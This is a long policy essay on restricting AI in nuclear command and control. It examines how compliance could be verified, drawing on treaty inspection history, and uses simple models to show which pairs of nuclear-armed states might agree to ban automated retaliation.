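Results from language models do not directly apply to most of the AI that militaries are developing for early warning. Software that separates missiles from other objects by their speed and shape does not judge whether to escalate. Operators can also test it on the many ordinary missile launches that take place.

Lin considers a use of AI safer if little depends on it, companies already pursue it commercially, people have time to review the output, and there is a clear way to tell whether it works. Operators should also be able to isolate the software and limit the damage if it fails. Predictive maintenance meets nearly all of these conditions, and the experiments gave no evidence against it. Filtering the data from a single sensor allows a clear test but little time for review. It is probably worth having as long as officers can still see the unfiltered readings.

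An AI system that gave officers only a single merged verdict on whether an attack was under way would do much worse by these criteria, because officers would have little time and nothing to check the verdict against. The experiments on automation bias support this worry but don't test it directly, since their participants were identifying aircraft on a survey screen.

The evidence is strongest against asking a language model for a recommendation during a crisis. Nobody can verify the answer, there is little time to review it, and asking again may produce the opposite advice. Using a model to explore scenarios months before a crisis is less dangerous because staff can repeat the question and debate the results.

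## Whether compliance could be checked

A government could promise to use language models only in exercises and not in its crisis conferences, but its rivals would have no obvious way to check whether it had kept that promise. American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators faced the same problem with missile treaties and learned to deal with most of it over about four decades. Their methods are hard to apply to software because they rely on weapons being bulky and slow to build.

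### How inspectors counted warheads

SALT I relied on satellites alone because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how later agreements, up to New START, added checks on the ground.

Under New START, each country gave the other a base-by-base list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and updated it twice a year. Between updates, each country notified the other when it moved or destroyed any of them. Each missile also had a unique identifier, which made it harder to pass off a substitute as the missile on the list.

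Even a dishonest list helps the other side. Russia declared a figure for each base, so a visit to one base could expose a lie. If Russia had declared only a national total, the United States would have needed to know about most Russian bases to disprove it.

Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, at short notice. Their hosts escorted them everywhere and checked their equipment for spying devices. At a missile base, the crew opened the front end of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. Most of the work was counting and measuring lengths. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so each country used satellites to look for undeclared ones. The treaty forbade jamming the satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets.

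Spot checks like these are good at detecting large violations. Suppose 10 of a base's 50 missiles secretly carry extra warheads and inspectors open one missile at random on each visit. Ten visits have an 89 per cent chance of exposing the cheating (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one missile in 50 is overloaded, the chance drops to 18 per cent, but one overloaded missile would hardly affect the balance between two large arsenals.

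The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical on the outside, so a banned missile could have been hidden among permitted ones. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, and the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. Inspectors could therefore tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector, without opening them.

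Each of the two countries also stationed about 30 monitors beside a missile plant on the other's territory. They checked everything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and produced little information.

### What changes with software

Fujimoto and Benz point out that such methods rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent. Suppose two command posts have the same computers, screens and staff, but a trained model ranks the strike options in one and a planner ranks them in the other. An inspector could not tell them apart from satellite images, or by walking through both without access to the software. Testing is equally hard to observe. A new missile needs test flights, which radar can track, but engineers can test a new model indoors.

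Inspectors with access to the software could record its digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the program and changes if the program does. A matching fingerprint on the next visit would show that the file was the same, but not what the program does. That is hard to determine for a trained model, even when inspectors can read the file. Fujimoto and Benz judge that mechanistic interpretability, the research field devoted to this problem, cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The fingerprint also would not show which program the computer ran between visits. An operator could load a different one in minutes and restore the declared version before the inspectors returned.

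Spot checks are less useful for finding AI, because a single copy of a model may be enough to influence a decision. That copy could be on the computer that produces the summary for the president's advisers. If a command system has 5,000 computers and inspectors examine 100 of them at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

Negotiators would also have to agree on where the system to be inspected begins and ends. Su and colleagues note that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition is much broader. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces includes linking nuclear command to the network that runs conventional operations. An inspector who followed the data from a nuclear command post would soon be looking at conventional war plans. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception*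 that technology with several uses obstructs arms control in this way, by changing what information an agreement can be built on.

### What an inspection gives away

States could often save money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame this mainly on monitoring. An agreement has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to show compliance, but not so transparent that the state becomes less safe. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information one side collects to check an agreement can also reveal targets or other capabilities.

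Counting warheads under a cloth reveals little that would help an attacker, but touring a nuclear command system could show which cables carry the launch order, where the back-up command post is, and how long the crew takes to authenticate a message. The inspectors' equipment might also carry malicious software into the building.

A leak from an inspection would hurt some states far more than others. Suppose a state can send its launch order by several independent routes, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of cutting each one. An inspection then reveals to the attacker how to cut one route with certainty.

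| Number of routes | Order gets through, before the leak | Order gets through, after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Two | 75% | 50% |

The state with six routes loses less than 2 percentage points, and the state with two loses 25. These numbers are invented, but any state with few back-ups would face the same problem. Such a state might also have no hidden submarines to fall back on.

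Proving compliance could endanger a state that fears decapitation. If inspectors proved that North Korea had no automated means of retaliation, they would also show its enemies that killing Kim Jong Un and a few others might prevent a nuclear response. North Korea may be safer if outsiders don't know whether its 2022 law reflects an automated system, standing orders or a bluff. A state with a secure arsenal would give up much less by proving the same thing, because its submarines would remain a threat even if its leaders had been killed.

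Even the two largest nuclear powers refused to let inspections endanger their forces. Baker notes that START I allowed either side to suspend nearly the whole inspection system while it dispersed its missiles and bombers in a crisis. A government with an insecure arsenal would surely demand a similar exemption for its command system. Inspections would then stop when the government was under the greatest pressure to let software take over.

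### Substitutes for inspection

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to full arms control for AI. They instead recommended confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and shared standards, that make states less likely to misread each other. Fujimoto and Benz also suspect it is too early for a treaty. Most such substitutes would reveal less about a state's systems than an inspection would, but they would also provide weaker evidence of compliance.

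The simplest approach is for a government to describe its procedures. India has published the outline of its system, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises it. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile force said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. Neither statement proves anything about the equipment. A detailed description would still be useful because spies and defectors might contradict it, just as a visit to one base can contradict a list. But a government that wanted to cheat could keep its description too vague to disprove. The word "currently" also leaves Russia free to change its position.

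A government could also invite foreign officers to watch a crew carry out a two-person launch drill. The officers would learn that this post has two-person equipment and that the crew knows how to use it, but nothing about other posts or about what persuades the crew that an order is genuine. Perimeter would have passed such a test, since officers in a bunker had to take the last step.

One-way data links, which let data leave a network but let nothing back in, offer firmer evidence. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other. If such a link ran from the warning network to a computer with an AI model, the model could receive the network's data but could not send commands back along the fibre. An inspector could confirm this by examining the device, but could not rule out a second cable or a memory stick. Wehsener and colleagues note that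 the Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010 although their network had no outside connection. The link also would not stop the model's advice from influencing decisions, because an officer could read its conclusion on one screen and act on it at another.

Physically separating the launch circuit from the computers that analyse warnings would come closest to the old treaty methods. The circuit would close only when someone turned a key, and an engineer could check the separation with a wiring diagram and a meter. A passed test would be good evidence against fully automatic launch from that console, though a hidden parallel circuit could defeat it. But few governments would let a foreign engineer near this equipment, because what he learned would be so useful to a saboteur. They might show him a training console instead, which would prove only that the design exists. Inspectors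 also could not check missile submarines on patrol, because no government would tell them where to find one.

Cryptography might allow some checks without a visit. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a government could use one to prove that a particular output came from a program it had declared, while keeping the program secret. Wehsener and colleagues list this kind of check among the ways to verify compliance. But the proof would cover only the calculations the government chose to submit, so the government could run a different model on another computer without disclosing it.

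Exchanges on testing standards could make a state's AI systems safer, though they would not reveal what it has installed. In a tabletop exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, participants worried that rivals would skip tests in their hurry to get AI systems working. Sharing test procedures might prevent this, but a government that shared too much would help its rivals build better weapons. The technical specialists thought that states could agree on standards without giving away sensitive methods. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a less encouraging study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex the safety technology was, the more trust the two sides needed to share it. A state could endorse a standard and then ignore it, but it would mainly be endangering itself, so it has less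 reason to cheat than on most promises.

Each state could check that the other answers an incident hotline of the kind Jiang proposed, but this would prove nothing about the other's software. Su and colleagues think a line for AI incidents could be especially relevant to India and Pakistan. A caller could lie about what had happened or use the line to delay a response to a real attack, so the receiving government would still need its own sensors.

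Su and colleagues also suggest agreements about behaviour rather than equipment, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. That agreement set rules for warships operating close to each other, and a captain could see when the other ship broke them. Similar rules could govern underwater drones near missile submarines. They would not work for decision support, because the rival sees only the final decision.

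### A more hopeful reading of the nuclear record

Baker is more optimistic. He finds that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, and that negotiators overcame objections that once looked decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors stand next to warheads. They agreed to this gradually, accepting inspections of intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones.

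This record partly reflects how little the monitoring was tested, since neither country seems to have tried to keep a force far above the agreed limits. Nobody knows how quickly the other would have noticed. The only allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections came in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate.

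Inspections of civilian nuclear programmes, which check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, are a closer parallel to checking software. Inspectors originally concentrated on sites that governments had declared. They missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, including some in Iraq that were in buildings next to ones they visited. Governments later gave inspectors wider access. Software inspectors who looked only at declared programs would repeat the original mistake, but a nuclear-armed state would find wider access the hardest thing to grant.

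His proposal for AI concerns training very large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could count the chips, and a tamper-evident log built into each one could record how its owner had used it. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking the chips would be no harder than some tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed.

Little of this would help inside NC3. A model that separates missiles from other hot objects can be small enough to train on ordinary equipment. A large language model does need many chips to train, but a company may have trained it legally for civilian customers. An officer could then copy it into a command post and run it on a single rack of servers. A rival could learn from chip inspections that a state had powerful models, but not where it used them. Baker's account of how trust grew is more relevant. Governments might begin with conventional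 warning systems or retired equipment, and develop the software equivalent of the soft cover before anyone proposed a visit to a working nuclear command post.

Detecting a violation is also useful only if the other side responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements its opponents have abandoned. The INF case partly supports this, since the United States took five years to leave the treaty after making its accusation. A government that hesitates when it has radar tracks of a banned missile will probably hesitate longer when it only suspects a violation involving software.

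### How much a violator would gain

Breaking out of a warhead limit before the other side can respond is difficult because adding warheads takes a lot of visible work. If crews could add warheads to one silo missile a day (a rate assumed for illustration), loading all 400 American silo missiles would take more than a year. Satellites could photograph the trucks, and Russia could use the time to load its own missiles.

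How quickly a state could break out of an AI restriction depends mostly on what the agreement lets it keep alongside its nuclear system. If the agreement allowed a state to build and test a model for conventional warning, an operator might need only to connect that model to the nuclear network, which could take minutes. If the state had to start from nothing and adapt decades-old equipment, the work could take years, as long as building missiles. A crisis would also increase the temptation to break out. In a crisis exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, participants distrusted many of the AI systems but were still willing to leave them running, partly to see how well they performed.

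| | Exceeding a warhead limit | Breaking a restriction on AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Months or years for a large change | Minutes if a tested program is ready, otherwise perhaps years |
| Chance of detection | High for large violations | Low, unless an insider talks |
| Violator's main gain | More weapons for a first strike | A faster decision, or surer retaliation |
| Main harm to the rival | Fewer of its forces might survive an attack | A greater risk of a mistaken launch |

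Cheating on AI is easier but usually less rewarding. If an insecure state secretly automated its retaliation, its rival would regret this only if the rival planned to attack or the system malfunctioned. The state also couldn't use a secret system to make threats, and revealing the system to frighten its rival would mean admitting that it had cheated.

Decision support is a partial exception. A state would gain an offensive advantage if it secretly used AI to plan and order a disarming strike faster than its rival could react. But it would still need weapons that can find and destroy the rival's forces, and those are easier to observe than the software.

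### When an unverified promise is worth having

A government that cares only about its own advantage will break a promise if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the penalty is 100 units, a 50 per cent chance of being caught deters violations that would gain the government up to 50 units, while a 1 per cent chance deters only those that would gain it up to one unit. An unverified promise is therefore reliable mainly when the government that made it has little wish to break it.

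American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russia's compliance with SORT once START I's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply because keeping a larger arsenal would be expensive. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Baker, dismissed SORT as "domestic political theater". The temptation to cheat was stronger under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

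The closest precedent for a promise about software in nuclear forces dates from January 1994, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. This meant changing the targeting data in the missiles' computers. Neither side could check that the other had made the change, and either could reverse it within minutes. The promise required little of either side and may have slightly reduced the harm an accidental launch would do. A Norwegian research rocket still alarmed Russia eight months after the promise took effect, and there is no sign that the promise reassured anyone on duty.

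A pledge on AI would do more if it changed what people do every day. A 2026 book by Vaynman finds that rivals who had relied on informal understandings sometimes turn to lightly monitored agreements when domestic politics on one side makes the future uncertain. Biden and Xi's statement at Lima could develop into such an agreement, with a written list of tasks reserved for people and a regular meeting to discuss it. The list would give officers grounds to object if a superior told them to connect a forbidden system. The more people a violation required, the more likely it is that one of them would reveal it.

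A pledge that cannot be checked is dangerous if a government relies on it. If American officials believed that China had kept AI out of its warning system, they might worry less about how that system would classify an exercise near Taiwan. A sensible government would accept the pledge but still act as though its rival might be breaking it.

Some of the benefit does not depend on the rival's honesty. Each government can fully inspect its own command system without sharing what it finds. Su and colleagues recommend that independent fail-safe reviews, like the one the United States conducted in 2022, also cover failures of AI models. In the earlier example of two rivals, one could cut the risk of a mistaken launch by over 40 per cent by making its own system much more reliable, even if the other did nothing.

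## Who gains and who loses in unequal pairs of states

A government that automates its retaliation endangers both itself and its rival, but it has little reason to consider the risk to its rival when it decides whether to automate. A simple model, using only invented numbers, can illustrate when two governments could agree on a ban.

Suppose automated retaliation gives a state extra assurance worth b a year. It also adds a yearly chance e of a mistaken launch, which would cost each side L:

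owner's net gain = b − eL

rival's loss = eL

If L is 1,000 and e is 0.001, the added risk gives each side an expected loss of 1 a year. A secure state with a b of 0.2 would lose a net 0.8 by automating, so it does not. An insecure state with a b of 1.5 would gain a net 0.5, so it automates, and its rival loses 1.

A ban would therefore make the secure state better off by 1 and the insecure state worse off by 0.5. The insecure state will agree only if it also receives a concession worth at least 0.5, and the secure state will give up no more than 1. The secure state cannot offer a promise not to automate its own forces as that concession, because it was never going to automate them.

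The gap between 0.2 and 1.5 reflects the prediction by Horowitz and colleagues that insecure states will accept more risk to automate, though they put no numbers on it. If a disarming attack is as bad as a mistaken launch, a b of 1.5 means automation prevents 1.5 disarming attacks every 1,000 years. The table varies the assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch (e) | State A's b | State B's b | Who automates without a ban | A's gain from a ban | B's gain from a ban |
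|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.5 | B | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.2 | 1.5 | B | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 2.5 | B | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two insecure states can both gain from a ban without any concession, as the bottom row shows. Each gets 1.5 from its own system but bears a risk of 1 from that system and another 1 from its rival's, so both end up 0.5 worse off than if neither had automated. But each would still gain 0.5 by cheating on the ban, whatever the other did.

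Safer automation can make a ban harder to negotiate. When e falls to 0.0005, the insecure state wants concessions worth at least 1 to give up its system, but its rival will give up at most 0.5 in return. They could still agree on a concession worth at least twice as much to the insecure state as its rival loses by making it, but such concessions are rare. When e rises to 0.002, the insecure state does not want to automate, and neither state loses anything from a ban.

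Mistaken beliefs matter as much as the real values. Suppose the insecure government thinks e is 0.001 when it is 0.002. It will automate and unknowingly lose 0.5 a year, so a ban would benefit both sides. Evidence about how such systems fail might persuade it to accept a ban without a concession. The insecure state may also wrongly expect the secure one to automate, in which case it will think a ban removes a risk of 1 and gladly sign.

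For early warning, e could be negative because better software might prevent mistaken launches, in which case a ban would hurt both sides. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, told ChinaTalk that people who turn the principle of human control into "no AI in NC3" are "profoundly wrong", because AI will greatly improve the detection of attacks. If he is right, the model supports a ban on automated launch but not the widest restriction.

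The model leaves out the possibility that a mistaken launch may hurt one side far more than the other. A government that hopes to destroy its opponent's missiles in a war loses something when this becomes harder, and the model does not count that loss. It also leaves out cheating, third countries, and substitutes for automation such as predelegation. It treats b as fixed, although b depends on what the rival builds.

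### The United States and Russia

American leaders would gain almost nothing from automated launch. McGuire recalled suggesting at the White House in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would want to use AI that way. McGuire thinks automation may suit Russia better.

The war in Ukraine may have increased both b and e for Russia. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists data on ballistic missile launches among the grounds for considering nuclear use. A country that has lost radars has more reason to fear missing an attack and fewer ways to check a false alarm.

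A ban on trained models in the launch decision would take almost nothing from Russia or the United States, and would give them little beyond some protection against a future leader who wanted to use such models. If the ban also covered rule-based systems, Russia would have to give up Perimeter. The United States would gain from that, provided Russia did not respond by launching on warning more readily. Russia would surely ask for something in return, perhaps limits on missile defences or on weapons that could reach its leaders within minutes.

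Russia and the United States would both gain more from a warhead limit. Russia would no longer have to fear that the United States would load its stored warheads onto missiles and submarines, and the United States would no longer have to fear a rapid Russian buildup. The United States would lose some freedom to prepare for war with Russia and China at the same time. That freedom may be worth less than it seems, because warheads beyond those in storage are slow and expensive to make. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said that doubling the American arsenal would not be a prudent use of money.

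The United States may not always bargain as a secure state. In May 2024 a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory argued for putting American ICBMs on trucks, partly because AI and better sensors could endanger American submarines. McGuire doubts that submarines are certain to stay hidden for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but he said that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. An American government that doubted its submarines could stay hidden would find automation more attractive. It would then be giving something up by accepting a ban, and Russia would have a reason to offer concessions in return.

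### The United States and China

The Biden administration faced the secure state's problem in November 2023, when it sought an understanding with China on keeping autonomy out of nuclear command. The two presidents met but did not set up formal talks on the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* notes that the United States had already promised human control on its own in 2022, so it had nothing new to offer. It adds that Chinese officials may have valued the idea less just because Americans had proposed it, a bias called reactive devaluation.

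A year later in Lima, Xi accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no public concession in return. He probably did so because the narrower text required him to give up nothing. If so, the Lima statement is weak evidence that China would accept a wider restriction.

China has more to lose than the United States from a ban on AI in early warning. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said the country could react within a few minutes and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. If he was describing a real capability, slower or less reliable warning would weaken it. Guerra writes that Beijing also sees American long-range precision weapons in East Asia as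 a threat to its ability to retaliate. The United States would keep these weapons under an AI restriction.

In October 2025 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI in NC3 while relations were so poor. Relations have since improved enough for the two governments to announce a dialogue on AI, but China still has its reasons for wanting fast warning. RSIS also notes that neither country's 2025 AI plan mentions nuclear command, and asks whether this reflects inattention or deliberate ambiguity.

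Ambiguity could be useful in negotiations. If Beijing thought the United States might automate, it would see more value in a ban that bound both countries. But it might also respond by automating first, so Washington probably did well to give up this ambiguity in 2022. The American promise is now less formal, because the 2022 version appeared in a Nuclear Posture Review and, according to RSIS, Trump has decided not to produce one. Vaddi said a Pentagon spokesperson had confirmed that the policy has not changed.

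Beijing has made a concession on Taiwan a condition for talks, but the United States would lose far more from that concession than it could gain from an AI restriction. Guerra therefore proposes that Congress write human control into law, which it could do without changing policy on Taiwan. Such a law would make the American promise of human control more credible to China, though it would not limit any of the weapons Chinese officials fear.

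Unlike an AI restriction, a warhead limit would give the United States a check on China's arsenal, the fastest-growing in the world. But it would deny China the additional launchers that make a disarming strike against it harder, so China's b would stay high. Deep American cuts or limits on missile defence would lower b, but the United States would have to make them while also facing Russia.

### India and Pakistan

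During the fighting in May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile hit Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is at most an eighth of the six minutes Reagan expected to have. Su and colleagues see this time pressure as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI. But software could not have determined whether the warhead was nuclear either, because a radar track does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

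India is also moving towards faster use. It now stores some of its Agni ballistic missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep the warheads attached. In late 2024 it was reportedly negotiating to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia. Some analysts conclude that India is building the means to launch on warning, despite its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

If India and Pakistan both came to value automation at 1.5, they would match the bottom row of the table, and a ban would benefit both without a concession. They could also agree on it before either had much to dismantle, since most of their warheads are still in storage. Pakistan has endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which includes a sentence on human control. India has no clear official position, though retired Indian officers have stressed human oversight and argued against letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

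India and Pakistan may be less alike than this suggests. India has submarines and much more territory in which to hide its launchers. If India is secure enough not to automate, Pakistan would want something in return for its own restraint. The strike on Nur Khan suggests this could be a mutual promise to keep missiles away from nuclear command centres. The two countries already have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. But a promise covering command centres would require Pakistan to say where its centres are, or at least name areas large enough to hide them.

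An equal ceiling on warheads looks easier for India and Pakistan than for any other pair, because India has only about 20 more. It would save both countries money and could save many lives. But Pakistan has reasons to resist a low ceiling. It relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger conventional forces, and it has developed missiles with several warheads partly to get through Indian missile defences. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to rely more on nuclear weapons if its rival gains a large conventional advantage from automation. If India gained such an advantage, Pakistan would be even less willing to accept a low ceiling.

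India compares its arsenal with China's, which is more than three times as large. China also gives India a reason to want faster warning, so an agreement with Pakistan to limit either warheads or AI would leave India at a disadvantage against China. A restriction that included China would suit India better, but China would then compare its own position with that of the United States.

### The United States and North Korea

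North Korea probably has the highest b of any nuclear-armed state, because its enemies might be able to prevent an order to retaliate by killing one man. If b is 2.5, as in the fourth row of the table, North Korea loses 1.5 from the ban and the United States gains only 1, so the two have no obvious bargain.

This calculation assumes that a mistaken launch would hurt both countries equally, but American retaliation would probably destroy the North Korean government. Suppose the harm from a mistaken North Korean launch were 1,000 for the United States and 3,000 for North Korea. The added risk would then amount to an expected harm of 3 a year for North Korea, so Kim would automate only if b were above 3. If b were 3.5, a ban would leave him 0.5 worse off, and the United States would gain enough from it to make up the difference. Whether Kim reasons this way depends on whether he is more afraid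 of a mistake by his own forces or an American missile aimed at him. His 2022 law suggests that he fears the missile more, since it also leaves open the pre-emptive use of nuclear weapons, even against a state that has none.

A ban on AI might leave North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation untouched, but a ban on all automatic retaliation, human or mechanical, would take away Kim's means of retaliating against a decapitation strike. The United States might value the broader ban at more than 1 because it would make an attack on the North Korean leadership less risky, and Kim would refuse it for the same reason.

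The concession Kim Jong Un would probably want most is a promise that the United States and South Korea will not try to kill him. After the strikes on Iran's leaders, he would have little reason to believe it. The United States also could not make promises on behalf of every country he fears. Su and colleagues write that Japan, which increasingly doubts American protection, may seek cyber and electronic weapons that could disrupt an enemy's nuclear command.

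A freeze on North Korean warheads would benefit the United States and its allies, because at the production rate Han estimates, North Korea could otherwise have two to four times as many weapons in ten years. But the freeze would stop Kim from making his arsenal more secure, and matching American cuts would give him almost nothing in return. Even if the United States scrapped nine-tenths of its stockpile, it would still have about six warheads for every North Korean one. The United States would have to offer him something else, such as relief from sanctions, and any American president who agreed would be accused of accepting North Korea as a nuclear power.

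### Britain and France

Britain and France have small arsenals but gain almost nothing from automated launch. A British submarine captain can open the letter of last resort, and France has told the United Nations that it attaches great importance to a human chain of command for autonomous weapons. By 2022, both had promised to keep nuclear use under human control. They would therefore give up nothing by accepting a shared restriction on launch decisions, and they would gain from any reduction in the risk of a mistaken Russian launch.

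They are much more exposed to AI outside NC3. In 2023 a House of Lords committee acknowledged that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an enemy's first use more likely in a crisis. Yet that December Britain joined the United States and Australia in plans to test AI that analyses sonar data to track Chinese submarines. With perhaps one armed boat at sea, Britain has more to lose than the United States if such methods spread.

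A warhead limit would stop France's announced increase and spare Britain the cost of following. It would do little to make either country's submarines safer. Both countries would also object if Russia tried to count their warheads against an American ceiling, since neither lets the United States decide how many it needs.

### Chance of war and damage

The earlier comparison of an AI restriction with a warhead limit used the expected loss (the chance of war times the damage) for the whole world. The result differs for each pair of states.

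A cap on North Korean warheads would help in a larger war with the United States, but a cap on either country's warheads would do little about a few missiles launched by mistake. Nearly all of the benefit in that case has to come from making such a launch less likely.

Nobody is negotiating a limit on warheads between India and Pakistan, but one could have an unusually large effect. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, a war with 100 small weapons instead of 250 left 72 per cent fewer people without food. To reduce expected starvation as much, an AI restriction would have to cut the chance of war by 72 per cent. Each additional weapon causes less additional starvation once a war is already large, so if the disputed soot estimates hold, South Asia might be where warhead limits save the most lives per weapon removed.

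A ceiling can also raise the chance of war. If a low ceiling reduced the damage from a war by 30 per cent but made a small state so insecure that it adopted launch on warning, a 43 per cent rise in the chance of war would cancel out the reduction (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). An AI restriction could also make war more likely if a government that gave up automated retaliation decided to launch on the first warning.

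Governments also have to consider how likely they are to reach an agreement. Suppose an AI restriction would reduce expected loss by 10 per cent and has a 60 per cent chance of success, while a warhead treaty would reduce it by 30 per cent and has a 15 per cent chance. On average, pursuing the AI restriction would then reduce expected loss by 6 per cent, and pursuing the treaty by 4.5 per cent. But the restrictions that governments accept most easily tend to be those that change least. If a pledge about the launch decision reduced expected loss by only 1 per cent, the treaty would be the better use of effort despite its low chance of success.

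### Do the two compete?

No talks on warheads are under way for talks on AI to displace, though the same small groups of arms control officials handle both subjects, and a government under pressure to disarm could cite talks on AI as proof that it is acting. Votes at the United Nations suggest that states lack the will to negotiate on warheads. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons with 150 votes, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

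Countries without nuclear weapons have pushed for both kinds of restraint at once. Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the UN General Assembly's agenda for 2026 and called for confidence-building measures, according to RSIS (2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons can embarrass states that refuse, but they have no missile defences or submarine-hunting forces large enough to use in bargaining with an insecure state. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also identifies rivalry and the divide between states with and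 without nuclear weapons as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

Limits on the stronger side's forces could make an AI restriction easier to agree on. Suppose American limits on missile defence or counterforce weapons reduced China's b from 1.5 to 0.9. China would then lose by automating, so it could accept a ban without further compensation. A badly designed warhead treaty could make agreement harder. If proportional cuts left a small arsenal more vulnerable and raised its owner's b to 2.2, that state would lose 1.2 from a ban, more than the 1 its rival would gain. The order of negotiations therefore matters less than whether the warhead limits make the smaller arsenal safer.

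### Trading AI restraint for limits on counterforce

In the most direct trade, the insecure state would give up automated retaliation and the secure state would give up some of its ability to disarm the insecure one. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that in calmer times countries might agree not to endanger one another's missile submarines and to compete elsewhere. He does not expect the United States to accept, because in a nuclear war it would want to find and sink enemy submarines, and it is probably far ahead in its ability to do so.

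That lead is also why China might give something in return for such a limit. In the model, the United States would accept a loss of up to 1 in exchange for a ban on Chinese automation. If its leaders put the loss from giving up submarine hunting altogether at 5, they would refuse. A smaller restriction, such as keeping underwater drones out of agreed areas near the Chinese coast, might mean a loss of 0.5 for the United States and a gain of 0.8 for China. The American loss could be smaller if China became better at finding submarines, because the United States keeps so many of its own warheads at sea. China is already gathering information on American bases. Su and colleagues report that a Chinese radar satellite believed to carry AI processors took images of the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

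Some concessions would require the secure state to give up very little. Guerra recommends joint systems for announcing missile launches, which would make false alarms less likely on both sides. Su and colleagues suggest that states that already cooperate on strategy develop common ways to assess AI risks. Such help could show an insecure government that its automated system is more dangerous than it thinks. But this help would not give that government another way to retaliate, so it is unlikely to be enough for North Korea.

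If the United States limited how long its drones could patrol in exchange for a Chinese promise about software, China's sensors would detect some of the drones that stayed too long, but the United States could not check whether China had kept its promise. American senators would probably reject a treaty that scrapped missile interceptors on those terms. They might tolerate limits on drone patrols, because the president could resume the patrols within days if the promise turned out to be false.
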